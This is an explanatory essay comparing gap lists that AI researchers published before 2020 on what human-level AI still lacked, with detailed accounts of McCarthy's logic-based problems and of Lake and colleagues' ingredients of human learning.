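# What AI researchers said was missing before 2020: where their lists agreed, where they differed, and which gaps closed

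## What these lists were and how they can be compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do. From the beginning, many of its researchers aimed at human-level intelligence, meaning the whole range of human mental abilities rather than a single skill such as chess. The field officially began in 1956 with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which the mathematicians John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky helped to organise. According to the proposal, quoted in Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), the organisers wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these within the summer. Russell wrote that researchers were still working on all of them more than sixty years later.

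A gap list is a published list of the capabilities or insights that its author thought AI still lacked for human-level intelligence. Each entry is an item. Such lists date back to at least 1961, when Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* set out five areas for research. In 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks adapted that title for his own essays, including *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*.

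Researchers wrote gap lists for different reasons. Brenden Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) wanted to steer research. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, they proposed ingredients for more human-like machines and suggested how engineers might supply them. Gary Marcus wrote *Deep Learning* (2018) to temper enthusiasm for deep learning, then the dominant method, because he feared that the field would settle on it and neglect riskier ideas. McCarthy wanted to explain slow progress. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he complained that the slowness had led colleagues to redefine AI so that people would still do the hard parts.

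These lists are not forecasts of when the gaps would close. Brooks thought finding the missing pieces would take hundreds of years. Russell also thought several breakthroughs were missing, but he warned against betting on a long wait. He recalled the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933. Leo Szilard read a report of the remark at breakfast the next day, went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

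### Four schools and what their systems could do

Logic-based AI, McCarthy's school, treated intelligence as knowing facts and reasoning from them to a decision. In *Concepts of Logical AI*, McCarthy (2000) described programs that store their knowledge, their goals and the current situation as sentences in logic, and that act by inferring which action will achieve the goals. This is a symbolic representation, which expresses knowledge as symbols and explicit relations between them. In Brooks's example, a program that stores "every cat is a mammal" and "Fluffy is a cat" can conclude that Fluffy is a mammal. It would work just as well if its programmer replaced "cat" with "g0537" throughout, because it uses only the relations between symbols. The link to real cats is made by its users.

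The school's best-known products were expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's knowledge within one field. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1983) wrote that their performance was often very impressive but called them "brittle", because they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned for. By the late 1990s the school also had general-purpose theorem provers, which ran very slowly, and faster ones that worked only on narrow classes of problem.

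The later schools had to take neural networks into account. A neural network consists of many simple units, very loosely modelled on nerve cells. A typical unit receives numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and maps the sum *s* to a number between 0 and 1, often with the function *f*(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)). The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. In a network for sorting photographs, the first layer receives the pixels, and one unit in the last layer might stand for "cat" and another for "car". Before training, the network's answers are useless. During training, the back-propagation algorithm compares each answer with the correct label, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight affected the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Training may use millions of pictures, each shown thousands of times.

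Deep learning means training neural networks with multiple layers between input and output. Marcus's example is a network that learns to read handwritten digits from images labeled 2, 3 and so on, without anyone writing a rule for what a 2 looks like. Researchers had taken up and dropped neural networks several times since the 1950s. A 2012 network changed their minds by nearly halving the previous error rate on the hardest test of object recognition. It had 60 million adjustable numbers and was trained on roughly a million pictures.

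Cognitive scientists, who study how the human mind works, judged this success by a different standard. Lake and colleagues saw intelligence as building models of the world. A system that has learned patterns can label what it sees, but one with a model of the world can also explain it, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan. When they wrote, deep networks were approaching human accuracy on some tests of object recognition and playing many simple Atari video games at or above human level, learning only from the screen and the score. The cognitive scientists' own programs were narrower but needed far less data. One that Lake published with two co-authors in 2015 could learn a new handwritten character from a single example.

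The critics of deep learning were united mainly by what they opposed, and their tradition goes back at least to the 1960s. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought that intelligence depends on grasping abstract relationships, like those algebra expresses with variables, and applying them to cases unlike any seen before. By 2018 deep learning held the records in speech recognition, image recognition and translation. Marcus accepted these results and wanted to keep the method as one tool among several. The dispute was over what the results showed, as an example from Brooks illustrates. In 2014 a Google program captioned a photograph "A group of young people playing a game of Frisbee". A person who could write that caption could also say whether people can eat a Frisbee, but the program could not, because it had learned only to map pixels to strings of words.

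Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward. Harm van Seijen's *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the learner first tries actions at random, and reward then strengthens the behaviour that works. A program learning the Atari game Breakout, for example, starts by moving its paddle aimlessly, scores whenever the ball breaks a brick, and gradually comes to favour the movements that lead to points. Researchers in this school see an intelligent system as an agent that senses its surroundings and acts on them, and they see intelligence as learning to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. Van Seijen's milestones run from a backgammon program in 1992 and a self-flying helicopter in 2004 to the Atari player of 2015 and AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, in 2017. Its predecessor AlphaGo had already beaten the champions Lee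 Sedol and Ke Jie, which Russell notes some experts had not expected before 2097. The recent successes used deep networks inside a reinforcement learner, so the boundary between deep learning and reinforcement learning was never sharp.

No school had built its case around large language models, which are very large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given "She put the kettle on to make a cup of", such a model assigns a high probability to "tea". It can produce whole answers by adding one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to be useful. Lists from before 2020 are worth checking against large language models because these models became the leading form of AI only after 2019, so the lists' writers were not describing them.

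### The six lists

Six gap lists are suitable for comparison. Each is explicit and itemised, dates from before 2020, and comes from a leading figure of a school or from someone of similar standing who worked between the schools.

- McCarthy's essay dates from the late 1990s, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed it as McCarthy (2007). It closes with a list of problems that lie between AI and human-level intelligence. In a related lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, he said that he wanted to describe the tasks ahead "independent of the AI methodology chosen".
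- Lake and colleagues (2016) listed ingredients of human learning and thinking that deep learning had mostly not yet incorporated.
- Marcus (January 2018) listed ten limits of deep learning as people then practised it.
- Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the 2018 edition of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, listed six issues that they expected to remain even if everything else in the book worked out.
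- Brooks published four essays on 15 July 2018, by the dates in Robohub's *Rodney Brooks on the future of robotics and AI* (2018). They contain several lists. The relevant one is in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, which sets out seven things that AI could hardly do at all.
- Russell (2019) discussed the breakthroughs still to come in a book about keeping control of advanced AI. An interview about the book, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, has a compact version with four items.

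Two researchers, Brooks and Russell, stood between the schools. Brooks was known for robots that run many simple behaviours at once without a full internal model of their surroundings. He thought all the main approaches fell short, and in a half-joking scorecard he gave each of them eight or nine points and a human child six hundred. Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, defined a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives.

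The authors judged AI by different standards. Marcus described the faults of one method, which another method might make up for. Lake and colleagues limited their argument to AI inspired by human thinking, and said it had little bearing on engineers who ignore psychology. A machine could therefore match people at a task without the ingredient that Lake and colleagues thought people use for it.

The largest omission from the six lists is people who thought existing methods would be enough with more data and computing power. They had little reason to write a list of gaps. Some leading deep-learning researchers did see shortcomings in their own field. Geoffrey Hinton worried about the number of labelled examples that networks needed, and both he and Yann LeCun called for more learning without labels, but Marcus reports these views from interviews and technical papers, not from an itemised list.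 None of the six is a neuroscience list. All ten authors worked at universities in the United States or Canada.

The six lists are not independent of one another either. Marcus cites Lake and colleagues on how few examples people need. Brooks quotes at length from an article on common sense that Marcus wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, so both lists include the question of whether Prince William is taller than his baby son. Agreement between Marcus and Brooks is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if Brooks had not drawn on Marcus's work.

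### Two obstacles to comparing them

The lists describe what was missing at different levels of detail. Brooks listed tasks, such as debugging a computer program. Lake and colleagues listed kinds of knowledge and ways of learning, such as an infant's understanding that solid objects persist. Some of McCarthy's items are requirements for a reasoning system, such as being able to take in a new fact without starting from scratch. One task may depend on many such mechanisms, and a machine may do it using one that nobody listed. Counting items is also of little help, because Brooks wrote that he "just chose seven" from many equally hard things.

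How broadly each item is defined can also distort any test of whether the gaps named on more lists were harder to close. Common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that nearly every adult has and assumes others have, is a very broad item. A broad item is more likely than a narrow one to match something on another list. It also has more parts, so some part of it is more likely to remain unsolved years later. If the gaps named on most lists were also the hardest to close, breadth alone could explain some of the pattern.

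The other obstacle is that the lists use terms inconsistently. Brooks calls "learn" a suitcase word, one that people use with many different meanings, and other terms have the same problem. Marcus and Russell both wanted machines to handle several levels of structure, but Marcus's main example was grammatical, a clause inside a larger sentence, while Russell was thinking of action, from small movements of a steering wheel up to a week-long project and a career. A program could parse every sentence correctly and still be unable to plan a week. Different terms can also overlap in meaning. Lake and colleagues wrote of "learning-to-learn" and Russell of "cumulative learning", and both meant, at least in part, that a system should use what it already knows to learn new things faster.

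It therefore makes sense to match items by the problem the author described rather than by its label. A gap is "widely named" if it appears in at least four of the six lists and "contested" if it appears in three or fewer. "Contested" does not imply that anyone argued against the gap, since an author may leave a problem out because it falls outside the subject, as grammar does in a textbook on reinforcement learning. The threshold of four is a convention, and one debatable match can change the class of a gap close to it.

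## John McCarthy's list from logic-based AI

McCarthy's essay closes with seven problems, which he thought amounted to one. He held that the key to human-level AI is building systems that succeed in the "common sense informatic situation". He used "informatic situation" to mean the information a thinker has, and might need, when it tries to achieve something.

Scientists usually decide in advance which phenomena a theory will cover. Astronomers who calculate orbits from Newton's theory of gravitation, for example, leave out the gas that escapes from a comet and the electromagnetic forces of the solar wind. To include these effects, they have to make a new theory. McCarthy thought almost all experimental AI was bounded in the same way, because a programmer had chosen what mattered before the program ran. Adding probabilities doesn't remove this limit, since somebody still has to list the possible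 outcomes first. In the common sense informatic situation, nobody has made these choices in advance. The known facts are incomplete, any fact might turn out to be relevant, and the thinker has to work out what to consider.

The essay goes back to a 1996 conference, but the online text cites a 1998 textbook, so McCarthy must have revised it after the conference. In the abstract of the 2007 journal version, he added that human-level AI would arrive in "maybe five years, maybe five hundred years", though he was inclined to bet on the twenty-first century.

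### The barometer problem

McCarthy's main example comes from an article in a physics journal about grading an exam question. The question asks how to find the height of a building using a barometer. The intended answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. If the mercury stands 4 millimetres lower on the roof than in the street, the building is about 44 metres tall, because mercury is about 11,000 times as dense as air.

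A student could also drop the barometer off the roof and time its fall. A three-second fall again gives a height of 44 metres, by Galileo's law *s* = ½*gt*². Or the student could compare the building's shadow with the barometer's, lower the barometer on a string and measure the string, or offer the barometer to the janitor in exchange for being told the height. The student could even count the storeys and multiply by ten feet, without using the barometer.

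Nobody could write down in advance everything an examiner needs to know to grade these answers. The janitor answer depends on what janitors know and what they might accept as a bribe. Even using Galileo's law depends on knowing that buildings have roofs and that an object dropped past the edge will reach the street. Students who give the intended answer have also inferred that only air pressure matters because this is a physics exam, an inference that physics itself doesn't cover. McCarthy wanted machines to make that step from an open situation to a bounded one themselves, and he expected relevance to be difficult to formalise.

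### Common-sense knowledge and a language for it

The first item on the list is common-sense knowledge. In *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, McCarthy (1990) hoped for a general database of common-sense knowledge that any program could use. It would include facts about what people know, believe and want. In the later essay, he still considered much of what belongs in such a database an open question, especially what it should contain about the effects of actions.

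Everyday concepts have no precise boundaries. For many rocks, there is no truth about whether they are part of Mount Everest, but it is definitely true that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed the mountain in 1953. McCarthy concluded that a machine must be able to draw firm conclusions from vague concepts, and that trying to define such concepts precisely is a waste of time.

The second item is a language that is "epistemologically adequate", a term from *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969). Such a language can express the facts that a person or machine can obtain. For example, people can measure the pressure and temperature of a gas, but they can't obtain the position and speed of every molecule, even though these would describe the gas in theory. McCarthy later gave the example of a shop clerk. A three-year-old knows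 that the clerk takes money, lets customers leave with what they have paid for, and objects if they leave without paying, but doesn't know what an employee is. An adequate language must be able to express this partial knowledge without requiring a full psychology of the clerk.

### Elaboration tolerance

The third item, elaboration tolerance, is the ability to take in a new fact about a subject without starting over. McCarthy (2003) studied it in *Elaboration Tolerance* through an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat them.

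The standard way to program this uses three digits, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. There are only 32 combinations, so a student's program can quickly find a solution with eleven crossings. If someone adds a sentence stating that there is one oar on each bank and the boat needs both oars to carry two people, a human reader sees that one cannibal can row across for the second oar, after which the original solution works. The program cannot use the new sentence because its three digits cannot represent an oar. A programmer has to redesign the program, which McCarthy called "education by brain surgery".

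McCarthy listed twenty such changes. Some should make no difference, such as learning that the boat is a rowboat. Others make the puzzle impossible, such as having four people of each kind. If one missionary is Jesus, four of each can cross, because he can walk on water. McCarthy admitted that he did not know how to write a logical version that would tolerate most of these changes. He also thought that one variant, with five of each and a boat for three, was impossible, until Joohyung Lee showed that it could be solved.

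### Nonmonotonic reasoning

People who read the original puzzle assume that the boat is usable as it stands, but they drop that assumption when they hear about the oars. Classical logic does not allow this because it is monotonic, meaning that if *p* follows from premises *A*, it also follows from any larger set that contains *A*. Nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can remove a conclusion, is the fourth item on the list.

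A simplified version of McCarthy's standard example starts with two premises, where "ab" stands for "abnormal":

- bird(*x*) ∧ ¬ab(*x*) → flies(*x*)
- bird(Pip)

The first means that any bird that isn't abnormal flies. Classical logic cannot derive flies(Pip), because Pip might be abnormal. McCarthy's solution, circumscription, is to assume that as few things are abnormal as the facts allow. Nothing here requires Pip to be abnormal, so Pip flies. Now add two more premises:

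- penguin(*x*) → ab(*x*)
- penguin(Pip)

Pip must now be abnormal, so the conclusion that Pip flies no longer follows, although both original premises still hold. McCarthy's full version distinguishes kinds of abnormality, so a bird that can't fly is not automatically abnormal in other ways.

The obvious alternative is to use probability and reason that, since most birds fly, Pip probably does. McCarthy and Hayes objected that people seldom have the numbers this approach needs, but by the end of the 1980s probabilistic programs were clearly preferable for many applications, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*. A probabilistic program also changes its conclusions when told that Pip is a penguin, however, and McCarthy expected that probabilistic reasoning, once fully formalised, would turn out to be nonmonotonic. The success of probability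 is therefore stronger evidence against the tool he proposed than against the item on his list.

### Contexts and introspection

The fifth item is "contexts as objects". "He's in the car" is true or false only in a context that fixes the person, the car and the time. McCarthy proposed writing holds(*p*, *c*) for "*p* holds in context *c*", so that a program could reason about the context itself. McCarthy (2004) gave the example of the name Holmes, which refers to a judge in American legal history and to a poet in literary history. A program that treats contexts as objects can state that the poet was the judge's father.

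McCarthy also thought that every context has unstated assumptions, so a machine must sometimes step outside the context it is using. For example, Boyle's law relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. If a program with this law built in found that temperature also matters, it would have to recognize that the law assumes a constant temperature. Few researchers took up his approach to contexts, which he said was "too bad".

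Introspection, the sixth item, is a system's ability to examine its own mental state. McCarthy noted that people need it at least to judge whether they are spending their thinking time well. It also matters for planning. When booking a trip with a change of planes, a traveller knows that the gate for the second flight is not yet available and that they can find it out on arrival. A robot without this kind of knowledge about its own knowledge might refuse to book the trip or search for the gate number forever.

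### Actions and the frame problem

The last item is action. McCarthy wanted a uniform solution to several puzzles about describing what actions do, the best known being the frame problem. McCarthy and Hayes came across it while trying to prove that a person can start a conversation by looking up a number and dialling it. The proof failed until they added the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking in the phone book. With *n* actions and *m* properties that can change, a programmer might have to write *mn* such statements. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is 100,000 statements, nearly all about properties that an action doesn't change.

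Nonmonotonic reasoning offers a shortcut, which McCarthy called the common-sense law of inertia. In simplified form it reads:

holds(*p*, *s*) ∧ ¬ab(*p*, *e*, *s*) → holds(*p*, result(*e*, *s*))

If *p* holds in situation *s*, it still holds after event *e*, unless something is abnormal. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a flaw in simple versions of this idea. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a victim, who should die. In another story with just as few abnormal changes, the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim lives, so minimising abnormality gives no reason to prefer the first story.

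A related difficulty, the qualification problem, is that nobody can list every precondition of an action. Wearing clothes is a precondition of air travel, but no travel agent mentions it. Another, the ramification problem, is that actions have side effects a program must account for. If a robot takes a cup containing a spoon out of a cupboard, the spoon moves too, but a program that applied the law of inertia carelessly would treat the spoon as still in the cupboard.

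Logicians eventually found workable answers to the frame problem as McCarthy and Hayes had posed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls this technical version "more-or-less solved". McCarthy considered all three problems "significantly solved", though he was not yet satisfied with the treatment of simultaneous and continuous events.

Philosophers had meanwhile taken up a broader version of the frame problem, about how a thinker can tell which consequences are worth considering. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the important result is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that part of the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. Jerry Fodor compared this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. Even with an efficient way of recording what stays the same, the robot still has to know what matters for its present purpose.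 This is much the same difficulty as in the barometer example, and it is the part of the frame problem that matters most for McCarthy's central claim.

### Heuristics, the gap missing from the summary

McCarthy described heuristics, the methods that guide a search towards a solution, as the largest qualitative gap between people and computers, but they are not among the seven items. He thought the speed of computers disguised the gap, since a machine can examine millions of possibilities that a person would never bother with.

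In one of McCarthy's variants of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, the characters have different hats, which they can swap. A person ignores the hats, but a program may waste time trying every possible exchange. McCarthy wanted to be able to tell the program to look for a solution without hat swaps, and to have it then solve the puzzle as easily as if nobody had mentioned hats. He would have been content with a general program that, given good advice, ran at a twentieth of the speed of a specialised one. But he reported that in almost forty years neither he nor anyone else had even got started.

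McCarthy did not explain the omission. It may come from a distinction he and Hayes made in 1969 between representing the world so that an answer follows from the facts and finding that answer. They thought most AI research had gone into finding answers, and they devoted their paper to representation. Most of the seven items also concern representation.

### Do these problems face every approach?

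McCarthy believed that his problems would apply to any approach to human-level AI. He said of researchers who used other methods and did not worry about elaboration tolerance that "maybe they just haven't noticed it yet". His claim is easier to judge if each item on his list is split into what it requires of a system's behaviour and what it requires because the system uses logic.

| Item | Demand on any human-level system | Demand of the logical method |
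|---|---|---|
| Common-sense knowledge | Know ordinary facts about objects, people and events | State those facts as logical sentences |
| Adequate language | Make use of partial, everyday information | Have a formal language that can express it |
| Elaboration tolerance | Take in a new fact without a redesign | Have axioms that allow added sentences |
| Nonmonotonic reasoning | Give up a conclusion when new facts undermine it | Extend logic, for example with circumscription |
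| Contexts as objects | Interpret statements by their setting and notice hidden assumptions | Have formulas that refer to contexts |
| Introspection | Judge what it knows and how well it is using its time | Have sentences about its own state |
| Action | Predict what an action will change and what it won't | Avoid writing out every non-effect |
| Heuristics (not in the summary) | Find answers without blind search | State advice as sentences |

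McCarthy was right, or nearly right, about the middle column, because a machine that could not do these things would fall short of human abilities however its designers had built it. His puzzle variants are in plain English, so anyone can put them to a neural network as easily as to a theorem prover. The items in the right-hand column are more specific to logic. Researchers who build robots without symbolic representations don't meet the technical frame problem in their daily work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, although their robots can still be wrong about where an object is. "Contexts as objects" and the adequate language are the most specific to logic, because McCarthy named them after parts of a formalism.

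McCarthy conceded some of this. He doubted that a human-level program would have a separate structure for each item, and in 2004 he allowed that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance without anyone understanding how to represent the information it used. He valued the logical approach for that understanding. He and Hayes had also wanted it for safety in 1969, because they thought it dangerous to evolve programs by simulated natural selection when a program whose intelligence its designer did not understand "might get out of control".

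### From 1959 to 2005

The core of the list is much older than the essay. *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy's 1959 paper, already included common-sense knowledge, reasoning about action and heuristics stated as sentences. It proposed a program called the advice taker, which people would improve simply by telling it things. In McCarthy's example, the task was to get from a desk at home to the airport, and the program would deduce from 17 premises about places, walking and driving that it should walk to the car.

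The strongest objection appears in the discussion printed with McCarthy's paper. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with countless millions of facts in memory would pick out the ones it needed, for example to consider whether taking a taxi would be cheaper. McCarthy replied that his simple example already raised the conceptual difficulties, and that solving them would make it easy to handle more complex ones. This was too optimistic. By 1990 he was describing everyday problems as ones in which the reasoner doesn't know which facts are relevant, and he thought fundamental conceptual advances were almost certainly necessary.

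Nonmonotonic reasoning and contexts as objects were added to the programme later, as ordinary logic proved too rigid. McCarthy himself said that elaboration tolerance was only "distantly implicit" in the 1959 paper. These additions partly reflect the problems logicians met when they tried to carry out the original plan, which is one reason they sound so much like logic. The aim hardly changed. In the abstract of his talk *The Logical Road to Human Level AI*, McCarthy (2005) still complained that most AI research used formalisms that could not express many facts known to young children. A year earlier, he had answered "No" to his own question of whether more of the same would be enough, with computers a thousand times faster or bigger neural nets.

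In 1959 McCarthy's ultimate objective was a program that learns from experience as effectively as people do, but learning is not among the seven items of the later essay. He had deliberately postponed it, arguing that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. In 2004 he still held that what a system can learn depends on what it can represent. He regarded learning to classify things, the task that would soon make deep learning famous, as a very limited kind of learning.

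## The ingredients of human learning named by cognitive scientists

Lake and colleagues began with learning, which McCarthy had postponed until a program could be told things, and asked how people learn so much from so few examples. After a 2016 preprint, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article in 2017 with 27 commentaries and a reply. The commentaries show how other specialists responded to the same list of ingredients.

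Lake and colleagues based the list on a distinction between recognising patterns and building models of what produced them. A network that has learned to tell whether a tower of blocks will fall can answer only that question. Someone with a model of the tower can also say what would happen if the table shook, if two blocks were glued together or if the bottom one were made of ice. Lake and colleagues thought people do both, with pattern recognition mainly making their models faster to use.

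### Learning a character from one example

The standard test of digit recognition supplies 6,000 training images of each digit. The best networks misclassified only 0.2% of test images, which is close to human accuracy, but Lake and colleagues did not think this meant the networks learned as people do. A person who sees one example of an unfamiliar character can recognise it in other people's handwriting, draw new versions of it, divide it into strokes and invent more characters in the same style. The Characters Challenge is to match all these abilities with as little data as people need.

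Lake's system, Bayesian program learning, represents a character as a small program for drawing it. The drawing program picks simple pen movements from a library, joins them into strokes and specifies how the strokes connect. Given a single image, the system looks for a drawing program that probably produced it. It can then run that program with small random variations to draw new examples of the character.

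After training on five alphabets, about 150 characters in all, Lake's system matched people at recognising new characters from one example. Deep networks with the same training had an error rate of 23%, compared with 4% for people. Networks trained on thirty alphabets still made two to three times as many errors as people. However, the designers of Lake's system had built in the assumption that characters consist of pen strokes, which the networks lacked. Lake's system also fell short of people in some ways. For example, it couldn't work out from several handwritten 7s that the crossbar is optional, as people can.

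### Learning to play Frostbite

Frostbite is a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue. The player can collect fish for extra points, but must avoid birds and bears and reach the finished igloo before time runs out.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained a program called the deep Q-network on 49 Atari games, and it reached human level or better on 29 of them. In each situation, the program estimates the total reward to expect from each possible action if it plays as well as possible afterwards. It did badly at Frostbite, which requires planning several moves ahead.

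Lake and colleagues compared the network with a professional games tester. Two of the researchers, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, also tried the game after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. In one of the commentaries, Michael Henry Tessler, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank added an experiment with 20 people recruited online, half of whom read a description of how the game worked before playing.

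| Player | Experience of Frostbite | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tester | About 2 hours | 4,335 points on average |
| Original deep Q-network | 924 hours | Under 10% of the professional's score |
| Best later version of the network | 5 hours | Under 2% |
| The same version | 100 hours | 8% |
| The same version | 200 hours | 44% |
| The same version | Full training | 172% |
| Ullman | About 15 minutes | 7,810 points |
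| Tenenbaum | At most 20 minutes | 6,710 points |
| Ten people without instructions | 5 minutes | 1,333 points on average |
| Ten people with instructions | 5 minutes | 2,440 points on average |

The original network had almost 500 times as much experience as the professional and replayed each frame about eight more times during training. Ullman and Tenenbaum's scores are informal, and both men had a stake in the result, so the online players are better evidence. Even without instructions, they averaged about 31% of the professional's score in five minutes.

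People can also change goals without starting again. A person who knows Frostbite can try to lose as quickly as possible, touch every floe exactly once, or beat a friend narrowly to avoid embarrassing them. The network would need retraining for each of these goals. Lake and colleagues expected that even changing the colours would ruin its play. Dileep George, of the AI company Vicarious, reported a similar failure in Breakout, where changing the screen's brightness badly hurt the network's performance.

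An early reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to the game with years of experience with objects and other games, while the network starts with nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point: people never start from scratch, so a machine that learns like a person must also bring useful knowledge to a new task. On this reading, the 500-to-1 ratio mostly reflects the benefit of prior knowledge and does not show that the network's learning method is 500 times worse.

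### Intuitive physics and intuitive psychology

Lake and colleagues called the first two ingredients "start-up software". They chose these abilities because children have them long before learning to write or play video games, and because later learning probably builds on them.

The first is intuitive physics. By two months of age, infants expect objects to keep existing, hold together, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another. At around six months, they expect solids and liquids to behave differently, for example that a liquid can pass through a barrier that stops a solid object. By their first birthday, they have begun to grasp inertia, support, containment and collisions.

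Researchers had not agreed on how the mind understands the physics of everyday objects. Lake and colleagues favoured the idea that people run a rough simulation, like the physics engine in a video game, which tracks objects with approximate weights and forces. Such simulations closely fit adults' judgments about whether a tower of blocks will fall. PhysNet, a deep network from Facebook, matched people at this task on photographs of real towers and beat them on computer-generated ones. But it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to learn this one task, and only for towers of two to four blocks.

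Intuitive psychology is the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. Before they can talk, infants distinguish agents from objects and expect agents to pursue goals efficiently. At about three months, they begin to distinguish a character that hinders others from a neutral one.

Infants might judge others by simple cues, for example by disliking anyone who blocks someone else's path. Lake and colleagues showed how quickly such a rule becomes complicated. If Ben stops Anna from reaching a box, he seems unkind, unless the box contains something dangerous that she doesn't know about, in which case he is protecting her. If she knows about the danger and wants the box anyway, he is being paternalistic. A rule based on cues needs a new exception for each case, whereas an observer who models what Anna and Ben want and believe can handle them all by asking which goals and beliefs would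 make their actions sensible. The same reasoning helps in the video game Frostbite, where a beginner who sees an expert avoid the birds can infer that they are dangerous without losing a life to one.

### Causal models, compositionality and learning to learn

The next three ingredients concern how people learn new models so quickly. The evidence for them comes more from older children, adults and the success of Lake's character program than from infants.

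A causal model represents the process that produced what the learner sees. Some neural networks could generate convincing digits, but by steps that had little in common with moving a pen. Lake's program was closer to real writing, though it did not model the muscles. The way people learn to write an unfamiliar character affects how they later perceive it, which is evidence that they use such causal knowledge. Children also run simple experiments, isolating one variable at a time to find out what causes what. Lake and colleagues thought the lack of causal models explained why image-captioning networks often named the right objects in a photograph but got the relationships between them wrong.

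Compositionality means building and understanding new wholes from known parts and rules for combining them. Someone who sees an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle can describe it as two wheels joined by a platform, with a post and handlebars, and can imagine other versions. A Frostbite player sees each new level as another arrangement of the same floes, fish and birds. Deep networks had some of this ability, because their later layers responded to parts of objects. But Lake and colleagues thought a full version needed explicit representations of objects and relations.

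Learning to learn, a term from the psychologist Harry Harlow (1949), means getting better at learning, so that new tasks need fewer examples. Children learn nine or ten new words a day from when they start to speak until the end of secondary school, often from a few examples of each. Neural networks could also benefit from earlier tasks, but much less. One system that had practised 13 Atari games for about 18 hours each needed one or two million frames of a new game to reach scores that would otherwise have taken four or five million. Even with this practice, it needed five to nine hours of play on the new game, while Lake and colleagues had the impression that people reached such scores in minutes.

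They thought these three ingredients depended on one another. Practising many games would help a system much more if it learned about objects and causes that recur in the next game than if it learned patterns of pixels.

### Fast inference

The last ingredient is a way to act quickly, since working out the consequences of a rich model takes time. In reinforcement learning, a model-based method learns how the world responds to actions and uses that knowledge to plan. A model-free method, such as the deep Q-network, directly learns which actions lead to reward and is fast but inflexible.

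The brain appears to use both model-free learning and model-based planning. Dopamine neurons fire in a pattern that closely matches the difference between expected and actual reward, which model-free algorithms use to update their estimates. Other experiments suggest that people also plan with a mental map, and that behaviour becomes more automatic with practice. Lake and colleagues suggested that the planning system might train the automatic one by simulating experience, perhaps during sleep or quiet rest. A neural network could similarly learn to guess the results of slow reasoning, so a system would not have to repeat every step.

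AlphaGo combined pattern recognition with search, but Lake and colleagues thought it still lacked most of the other ingredients. It had learned from at least 100 million games, whereas Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 in his life. A good human player can also adapt to a board with holes in it or an unusual shape, but AlphaGo's programmers would have had to alter and retrain the program.

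Lake and colleagues left language off their list, although machines were far behind people at it. They said a complete project must have language "at its core", but they expected language to be easier to understand once researchers had dealt with the abilities children have before they speak.

### What the commentators wanted to add

Most commentators accepted the ingredients but thought something else was missing. By the grouping in Lake and colleagues' reply, 14 of the 27 commentaries contained at least one suggested addition, and several contained two.

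| Suggested addition | Commentaries |
|---|---|
| A body and physical action | 5 |
| Learning from other people, including culture and language | 4 |
| Curiosity and the ability to set one's own goals | 4 |
| Emotion | 3 |
| A variety of network designs working together | 1 |
| Flexible routing of signals, as on the internet | 1 |
| Getting a joke | 1 |

This is a minimum. Other commentators asked for reasoning by analogy, separate functions that set goals and monitor progress, and decisions that people can understand, but the reply's list doesn't include any of these as a type.

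One argument for giving machines a body was that action shapes understanding. Ludovic Marin and Ghiles Mostafaoui argued that a chair is hard to define by its shape but easy to define as something to sit on. They also cited an experiment in which a dot moved in a perfect circle but slowed down at the top and bottom. People saw an ellipse, apparently because a hand drawing an ellipse slows down in this way. Lake and colleagues agreed that physical experience probably helps people acquire intuitive physics, but saw no reason why a simulated body in a simulated world could not help a machine in the same way.

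Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who works on robots that learn as children do, pointed out that engineers had to give deep-learning systems a separate objective for each task, while children choose their own. Robots that seek out whatever they are currently improving at can acquire skills in an order similar to human development. Lake and colleagues agreed that curiosity was needed, but wanted it to extend to causes as well as movement and sensation.

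Dominik Güss and Dietrich Dörner argued that feelings guide thought. They said anger makes people perceive and decide quickly, with little planning, while unease after several failed attempts makes them reconsider their approach. Lake and colleagues did not know how to turn such an "uneasy feeling" into a working program.

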